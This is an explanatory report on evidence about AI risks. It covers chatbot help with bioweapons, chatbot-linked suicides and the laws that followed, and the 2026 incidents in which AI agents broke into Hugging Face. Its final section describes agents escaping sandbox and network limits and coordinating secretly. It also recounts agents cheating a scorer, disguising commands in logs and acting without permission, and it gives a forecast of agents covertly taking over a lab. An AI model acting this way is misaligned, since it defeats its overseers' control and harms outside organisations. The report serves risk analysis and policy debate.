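In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn counted evidence as good only if it showed that the model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere, which is the test of marginal risk, and that lacking it is a serious obstacle. If 99.9% of the difficulty lay in something other than knowledge, such as materials or manufacturing, even a perfect chatbot could remove only the remaining 0.1%.

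None of the cited works met both conditions. Several citations led back to the student exercise, and others to statements by Anthropic, which gave the company's conclusions without its data. 1a3orn mainly objected that a study with no comparison group would have looked alarming whether or not chatbots added any risk.

The criticism of the evidence has held up better than the criticism of people's motives. 1a3orn suspected that Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this work, got the results it wanted. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of another group funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the funder had hardly ever suggested what to study. Other readers noted that the policy paper explicitly did not call existing models too risky. One of the second study's researchers accepted some of the criticism, and the team said it was mainly worried about future models.

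An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity group with researchers who worked on the early studies, added that people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. That is probably true, but the secrecy makes errors hard to find. The employee conceded that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. Someone replied that a group that wants laws based on secret information must make the rest of its reasoning exceptionally easy to check.

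Two studies from January 2024 made the missing comparison between people with and without AI help. At RAND, a research institute, teams planned an attack on paper with or without a chatbot, and there was no significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students written tasks. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. A more worrying RAND report from 2025, quoted by Futurism, concluded that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". However, it examined the guidance that models gave, not what novices achieved by following it.

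### The randomised trial

Hong and colleagues tested the third link in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which left the safety filters off for the study. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

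The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people in the chatbot group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

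Chatbots may still have been useful despite these results. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if chatbots doubled the odds of success.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with a chatbot was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could also have reduced success. The estimated probability that they helped at all was 85.5%. A larger share of the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers chose the combined analysis only after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight, but a modest benefit is the most plausible reading.

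The participants' experience helps to explain why the written tests had suggested a bigger effect. Chatbots often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, chatbot users became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them. Heavier chatbot use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for that analysis.

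The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and some tasks were easier than the real ones. But they had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for analysis, so more skilled users might have got more help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

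The trial's greatest weakness today is its age. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Safeguards before proof

Two of the three companies introduced safeguards long before the trial's results came out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which included measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons work. The company described this as a precaution, because it had not established that the model was dangerous but, given rising test scores, could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. In July 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT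 agent, which can browse the web and operate software, in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month later.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, which began about a month after the model's release. The result suggests that the model gave novices modest help at most, so Anthropic's precaution may have been unnecessary for it. But the interval is too wide to call the precaution a false alarm, and Anthropic had to decide before the trial took place.

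By 2026 the uncertainty extended to trained scientists as well as novices. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, which restrict a wide range of biology questions whose answers could be used for either medicine or weapons.

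Anthropic also described five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude for research of this kind, some of it with state or military connections. The scientists had evaded its ban on users in their regions. Anthropic withheld their names and did not assert that any of them intended harm, but Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The cases are evidence that scientists in sensitive fields want these models and will hide their identity to get them, but not that anyone carried out or attempted an attack. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the cases.

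Some experts still consider the present danger small. According to the Greek news site Enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times in September 2026 that the effect of chatbots on biological risk had so far been relatively limited. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology.

### What "cannot rule out" means

When a developer says that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it means that its tests did not show the model to be safely below a threshold. The model may still be below that threshold, and the statement is not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

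The randomised trial shows how little the phrase can mean by itself. Its interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data cannot rule out either that chatbots doubled novices' success or that they slightly reduced it. Reporting only one of these possibilities would be misleading.

A developer may have to say it "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, either because the model has become more capable or because the tests have become too easy. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a high score can't show that it lacks the ability. A company with poor tests could therefore keep saying "cannot rule out" about a harmless model for years. The phrase is informative only if the company also states what test result would have ruled the ability out.

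This approach reverses the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol, because developers restrict a model until tests show that the danger is small. But developers still choose the thresholds and run most of the tests, as Kehoe's laboratory did.

### The cost of caution and the evidence that could change minds

The case for early safeguards depends on the size of the possible loss. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that anyone can download, and that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of these come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million), so 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier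 pandemic.

The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists. If that number were ten times smaller, the expected toll would still be about 10,000 a year. If almost nobody wants to attempt such an attack, as one commenter on *Propaganda or Science* suspected, making one easier would add very little danger.

Safeguards can also lead to deaths if they delay medical research. According to SFist, some scientists warned in the New York Times that tighter limits could slow drug discovery. 1a3orn argued that if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Critics answered that the relevant worst case is a pandemic rather than more attacks on that scale. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad a rare disaster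 could be, as it was with nuclear power.

Filters are a crude way to separate beneficial research from harmful research. Anthropic acknowledges that the same information can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent. In two of its five cases, the filter let most of the work through by design. In another, a reseller's platform automatically switched to a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. One company's filter may therefore hinder honest researchers without stopping people determined to evade it, unless other developers have similar filters. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users in a trusted programme. That would help established laboratories, but it could exclude capable researchers who lack the right affiliation.

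A company can remove or loosen a filter as soon as better evidence appears, but nobody can recall an open model after people have copied it. The argument for acting on thin evidence is therefore stronger for open releases than for models that a company runs on its own computers.

A larger trial would be more useful than more red-teaming. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial. If a trial of that size used current models and well-trained users and found almost no difference, the argument for strict filters would be much weaker for novices, though not for skilled scientists. A clear increase in success would be strong evidence against the companies' claim that chatbots only repeat public information.

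People who think the danger is exaggerated should also reconsider if police catch an untrained plotter who completed difficult practical steps with a chatbot's help, even if the plot failed. Supporters of the current filters should reconsider if records show that refusals delayed many medical projects while people trying to evade the filters switched to other models.

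## Chatbots and self-harm, a documented harm with disputed causes

People have harmed themselves after conversations with chatbots, whereas no biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help is on record. Families can name the person who died and often have the transcripts, but nobody knows how many of these deaths would have happened without the chatbot. Critics who say that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms often have these cases in mind.

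In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* published one of the first reports, about a man who died by suicide after weeks of telling a chatbot about his fear of climate change. Two later American cases did far more to change the law and the products.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or famous personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had taken too few precautions against an inappropriate relationship that drew her son away from his family, and that the app responded inadequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

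A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), she treated the chatbot as a product. The distinction matters because makers of defective products can owe damages, while the US Constitution protects most speech. But at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so she made no finding about why Setzer died. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers worked on the case, called it especially notable that she kept the founders as defendants.

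In January 2026, Garcia and the families in four other cases agreed to settle. The parties did not disclose the terms of the agreement, which was "in principle" and still needed a court's approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. A settlement does not determine what caused the harm. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, although it still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

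Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that the chatbot validated his most destructive thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes another allegation, that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

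OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's response, which blames Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This and the family's account could both be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful replies. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This makes the family's account more plausible, but it doesn't show that different replies would have saved Raine.

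The case moved slowly in 2026. In February a judge combined it with eleven other suits and put all twelve on hold until another judge took charge, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI wanted the suits combined, and the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the new judge had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs.

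### From the first report to the first rules

In May 2025, New York passed what was probably the first American rule aimed at this harm. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a person. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, about 31 months after the Belgian report and a year after Garcia's lawsuit.

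California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to publish a protocol for preventing chatbot content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users at risk to a crisis service such as the 988 line. When a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and say that it is not human. The company must also take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

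On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom feared this would amount to a complete ban for minors. He had made a similar choice about frontier AI, signing a disclosure law after vetoing a bill that would have limited releases. Unlike the frontier AI bills, the chatbot bills concerned deaths that had already happened. Those deaths made it easier to pass a law, but the legislature and the governor still disagreed about how strict it should be.

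In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, began an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The commission can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but the process can be slow. A similar study of social media took almost four years to produce a report.

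Companies changed their products sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In August 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

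States also used existing laws. Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in 2026, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI deceived people by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. A state may be able to prove that a company misled customers without showing how many people the product injured, so this approach suits a harm of unknown size.

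The eight states also cite the families' lawsuits, but Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that those allegations do not by themselves establish liability. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Democrats control the legislature that passed SB 243, so the concern comes from both parties.

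### The missing comparison

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

The figure is alarming, but it mainly measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many people ChatGPT harms. Suicide kills roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at the same rate and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, the expected toll among all 800 million would be:

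800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

That is almost 1,400 a week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview and got about 1,500.

Some of those people would have discussed their distress with ChatGPT simply because they used it for many other things. Journalists and lawyers could therefore find many upsetting transcripts even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. A few dozen lawsuits are a tiny fraction of 72,000, and there could be that many whether chatbots slightly raised the number of deaths, slightly lowered it or left it unchanged.

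The calculation also doesn't show that the companies are blameless. If ChatGPT increased its users' risk by 1%, it would cause 720 extra deaths a year, which nobody would notice in the total. A 1% reduction would save 720 people a year, who would be equally hard to identify.

Both starting figures are rough. ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population, and suicide rates vary widely with age, sex and country. The 1.2 million may include many of the same people from one week to the next, so multiplying it by 52 could exaggerate the annual number. Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate in detection matters. A system that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false cases a week, two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

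National statistics have not shown a clear effect of chatbots on suicide. The US suicide rate fell slightly, from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 13.7 in 2024. This is some evidence against a very large effect in those years, but ordinary variation could hide a small one. The figures also don't cover the period after 2024, when ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled.

Transcripts can still provide evidence that death rates can't, because they show how the chatbot replied. If it discouraged a frightened teenager from talking to his parents, the company should fix that fault regardless of the chatbot's average effect on other users. A jury could also reasonably hold the company responsible for one death even if the product prevented more deaths than it caused. Similarly, a manufacturer can be liable for an airbag that explodes, even though airbags save many lives.

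### Studies that could find an effect

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase over a rate of 9 per 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 4.8 million people in each group for a year. Smaller trials can measure loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts, which are much more common but predict deaths imperfectly.

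AI companies could run trials on the larger scale by releasing a new version to randomly chosen users. OpenAI could compare how often two versions give unsafe replies, and how often their users later show signs of suicidal planning. But it would not learn which users had died unless somebody linked its accounts to death records, which would raise serious privacy concerns.

Independent researchers could instead compare chatbot use among people who attempted suicide with use among similar people who did not. The main difficulty is that distress may lead people to use chatbots more, so heavy use could be a symptom. Comparing the same person's weeks of heavy and light use would account for stable differences between people, but not for a sudden crisis, such as a bereavement, that increases both chatbot use and suicide risk.

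Researchers could also study what happens when the products change. For example, they could check whether hospital admissions for self-harm changed more among 17-year-olds than among 18-year-olds after Character.AI restricted users under 18. A difference would suggest that the app affected self-harm. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against an effect, because many teenagers never used the app and others could switch to a competitor.

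### What researchers have found so far

The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed for treatment. In a trial published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, more than in the waiting group. But staff monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. Comparison with a waiting list can also make a treatment look better than it is, because the people waiting know they are getting nothing.

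OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT use in a four-week trial with 981 adults. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the trial randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it for longer. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Perlis and colleagues published a survey of about 21,000 American adults in January 2026. People who used generative AI daily had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate symptoms of depression, but this survey also could not show whether the depression or the AI use came first.

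Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, often by reinforcing delusions. They also found patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively. The search probably missed harmful cases, since staff don't routinely ask about chatbots. But some of the 38 would have got worse anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people chatbots made ill.

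In 2025 McBain and colleagues tested chatbots' replies directly by putting each of 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question was. The chatbots mostly handled the least and most risky questions as the clinicians would have wished, but were inconsistent on those in between. These results help developers find faults, but they don't measure what happens to users, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

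Reports of lives saved need the same scrutiny as reports of deaths. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. They may be right, but the survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have stopped having these thoughts without the app. No study has yet shown whether general-purpose chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

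### How a death becomes an incident

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article or other report of an alleged harm. Editors review it and group reports of the same event under one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and group them by event. The software can process far more articles than human editors, but it may misread an article or split one event into several.

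Both databases depend heavily on what becomes public. A suicide usually appears in them only if relatives find the conversations and speak publicly, and a journalist then reports the case. The databases therefore miss deaths that families keep private, and many cases in countries whose press they cover poorly. Near misses are even less likely to appear, and neither database is designed to count people whom a chatbot helped.

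Lawsuits can make one event look like many. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports 30 new lawsuits over a single attack. *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (Law360, 2025) records that a murder-suicide in Connecticut led to a state case for the mother's estate and a federal case for her son's. The number of suits can also be uncertain. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) gives 13 coordinated cases, but the court's order lists 12, probably because the judge left out one whose lawyers had not shown that they gave proper notice.

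The suits also describe different harms. Of the seven sets of plaintiffs who first asked the San Francisco court to combine their cases, four sued over a death and three over harm to themselves. Some alleged events may not have happened as described. In October 2026 a man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. A database can accurately record the allegation, but counting it as a proven injury would overstate the harm.

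A rising total is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, an increase of 56%. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to 300 million. If all the incidents had involved ChatGPT, incidents per user would have fallen by almost half (1.56 ÷ 3 = 0.52). But the database covers everything from chatbots to self-driving cars, so no single user count is the right divisor.

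Publicity can also raise the number of reported cases. After Garcia sued, other families had a reason to search a child's phone, and lawyers and reporters knew what to ask. The family of a girl in Colorado who died in November 2023 did not sue until September 2025. A chart of cases by report date would show her death as part of a rise in 2025.

Frontier AI laws require incident reports about catastrophes, but from July 2027 SB 243 will also require companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Companies do not have to report how many users they have or how long those users spend talking to the chatbot, so more referrals could mean more distress, more users or better detection. A company that improved its detection could look more dangerous than a competitor that missed most of the warning signs.

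## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence that AI systems might escape human control came almost entirely from theory and laboratory tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found that experts agreed existing systems posed no meaningful risk of this but disagreed sharply about future ones. Part of the concern came from mathematical models in which most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a capable system that had learned the wrong goal would have a reason to evade its overseers. But some of these models assumed, for simplicity, that a system was equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training, which is not true of real systems.

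The laboratory evidence had grown by February 2026, when the second edition appeared. It describes an experiment in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues wrote that for a real loss of control, an AI system would need the ability to undermine people's control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to. Current systems still lacked the ability, partly because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress.

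### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

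OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break a particular program in a particular way and return a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some of those 198 may have no solution. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products to find out what the models could do.

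Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. By 8 July, agents that were stuck had found ways around both restrictions and were leaving messages for one another on an internal service. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days examining what happened next. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

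The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how the string was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hugging Face's investigators, working from about 17,600 recovered actions, had believed the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks.

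Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent held back because it had no permission, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Some refused, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the disguises were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. More skilful disguises could have escaped notice. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not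 rule out that it had misled them.

The recorded damage was small. The agents gained control of several Hugging Face servers, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to this test or a similar one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They also entered an application on another company's cloud service and took over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

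OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The first messages appeared in May, and an OpenAI team noticed messages and unauthorised internet access late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Security staff repaired it, which happened to delete the messages, and testing resumed. The managers in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, eight days after they entered Hugging Face's servers.

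### Other cases

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so an agent could attack a real company without any sign that it had left the exercise. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that agents knowingly exceed their authority than the OpenAI attack is, although the result for the organisations was the same.

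In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of these incidents public. The complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has yet tested the allegations.

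### When small failures predict large ones

Safety engineers call an event an accident precursor if it contains part of the sequence leading to a disaster. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and staff found the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could expose the core. His warning did not reach other plants, and 18 months later operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with their reactor at nearly full power.

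In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA jet flew into the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then created a confidential system through which pilots at any airline could report near misses.

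The small failures in these cases predicted the large ones because they followed the same sequence of events and stopped short of disaster only by luck. The number of small failures is a much less reliable predictor. A factory can reduce cuts and falls without making an explosion any less likely, because explosions have different causes.

American nuclear regulators therefore ask how close each event came to damaging a reactor core, given which protections had failed and which were still working. If two independent protections remained, and each fails 1 time in 100, the chance of core damage was 1 in 10,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

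The same questions can be asked about the July attack, though without reliable numbers.

| Protection | What happened in July | How well it might work |
|---|---|---|
| The models' own restraint | Most agents that found the message board during the attack joined in | ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce such behaviour more than 100-fold, according to OpenAI's later tests |
| Isolation | Agents got around it, and did so again after the repair | OpenAI has strengthened it, but another agent escaped in September |
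| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | OpenAI was not using it on these tests | OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| The victim's defences | Agents got in, but Hugging Face detected and contained them | Unknown for agents that try harder to hide |
| Shutdown | OpenAI stopped the tests after it noticed | Unknown for agents that resist |

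OpenAI's estimates are encouraging, but the company made them after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The protections were also far from independent of one another. An agent that found a way past a restriction could share it with hundreds of others through a message board, much as a single fault in a nuclear plant can disable several safety systems at once. A barrier that stops 99 attempts in 100 may therefore offer little protection against a large group that keeps trying.

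### What the break-ins leave open about catastrophe

Agents can exceed their authority, break into another organisation's computers and cooperate for days without a person telling them to, and since July this has been an observed risk. The attack was at most a near miss for the larger danger of loss of control, in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing.

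The circumstances made bad behaviour unusually likely. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, given some of them tasks that were probably impossible, and let them keep working for days. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A company that uses an agent to prepare invoices should expect a much lower rate of misconduct.

But the behaviour began before this test. OpenAI found that attempts to probe computer systems and send unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that helped to produce the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. The company can't simply leave every safeguard on, because it needs to test dangerous abilities without its usual filters, but monitoring the agents would not have interfered with the test.

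As with biological attacks, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weakly reassuring. Suppose that OpenAI did lose control of agents 80 times, and that each time carried the same independent chance of disaster. Even if that chance were 3.7%, the probability of seeing no disasters would still be about 5% (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record is also compatible with a zero chance of disaster. Most of the incidents were probably too minor to become disasters, but future agents may be more capable than the ones involved.

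One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity, thought that within six months agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken its monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take over its research. The July attack is evidence mainly for the early steps of this forecast. The later steps require a company, and eventually governments, to keep giving work to compromised systems without noticing. People who find that implausible can still accept everything in the two reports.

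Near misses can also make people complacent. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people tended to treat a near miss as a success and took more risk after learning of one. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake in early July, when they fixed the crashed service and restarted the tests.

### How companies and governments reacted

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. It also delayed its largest planned training run, but restarted it on 28 August and began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. On 20 September an agent escaped its restrictions during another training run. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before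 staff stepped in. The company then paused more work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the company's decisions "reckless". He also cited recent warnings about human extinction (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley chaired a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. There he argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

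The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An official at the Federal Trade Commission also confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can't explain why it started.

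Public concern about AI was already high before July. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only a clear rise on the same question in late 2026 would suggest that the break-ins had changed many minds.

### Whether the break-ins moved policy more than arguments had

In 2023 several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept training larger models. OpenAI paused some of its training within about a month of the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins probably changed the company's behavior more than the earlier warnings had, although OpenAI also attributed its new safeguards to Astra's abilities, which would have required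 some of them anyway.

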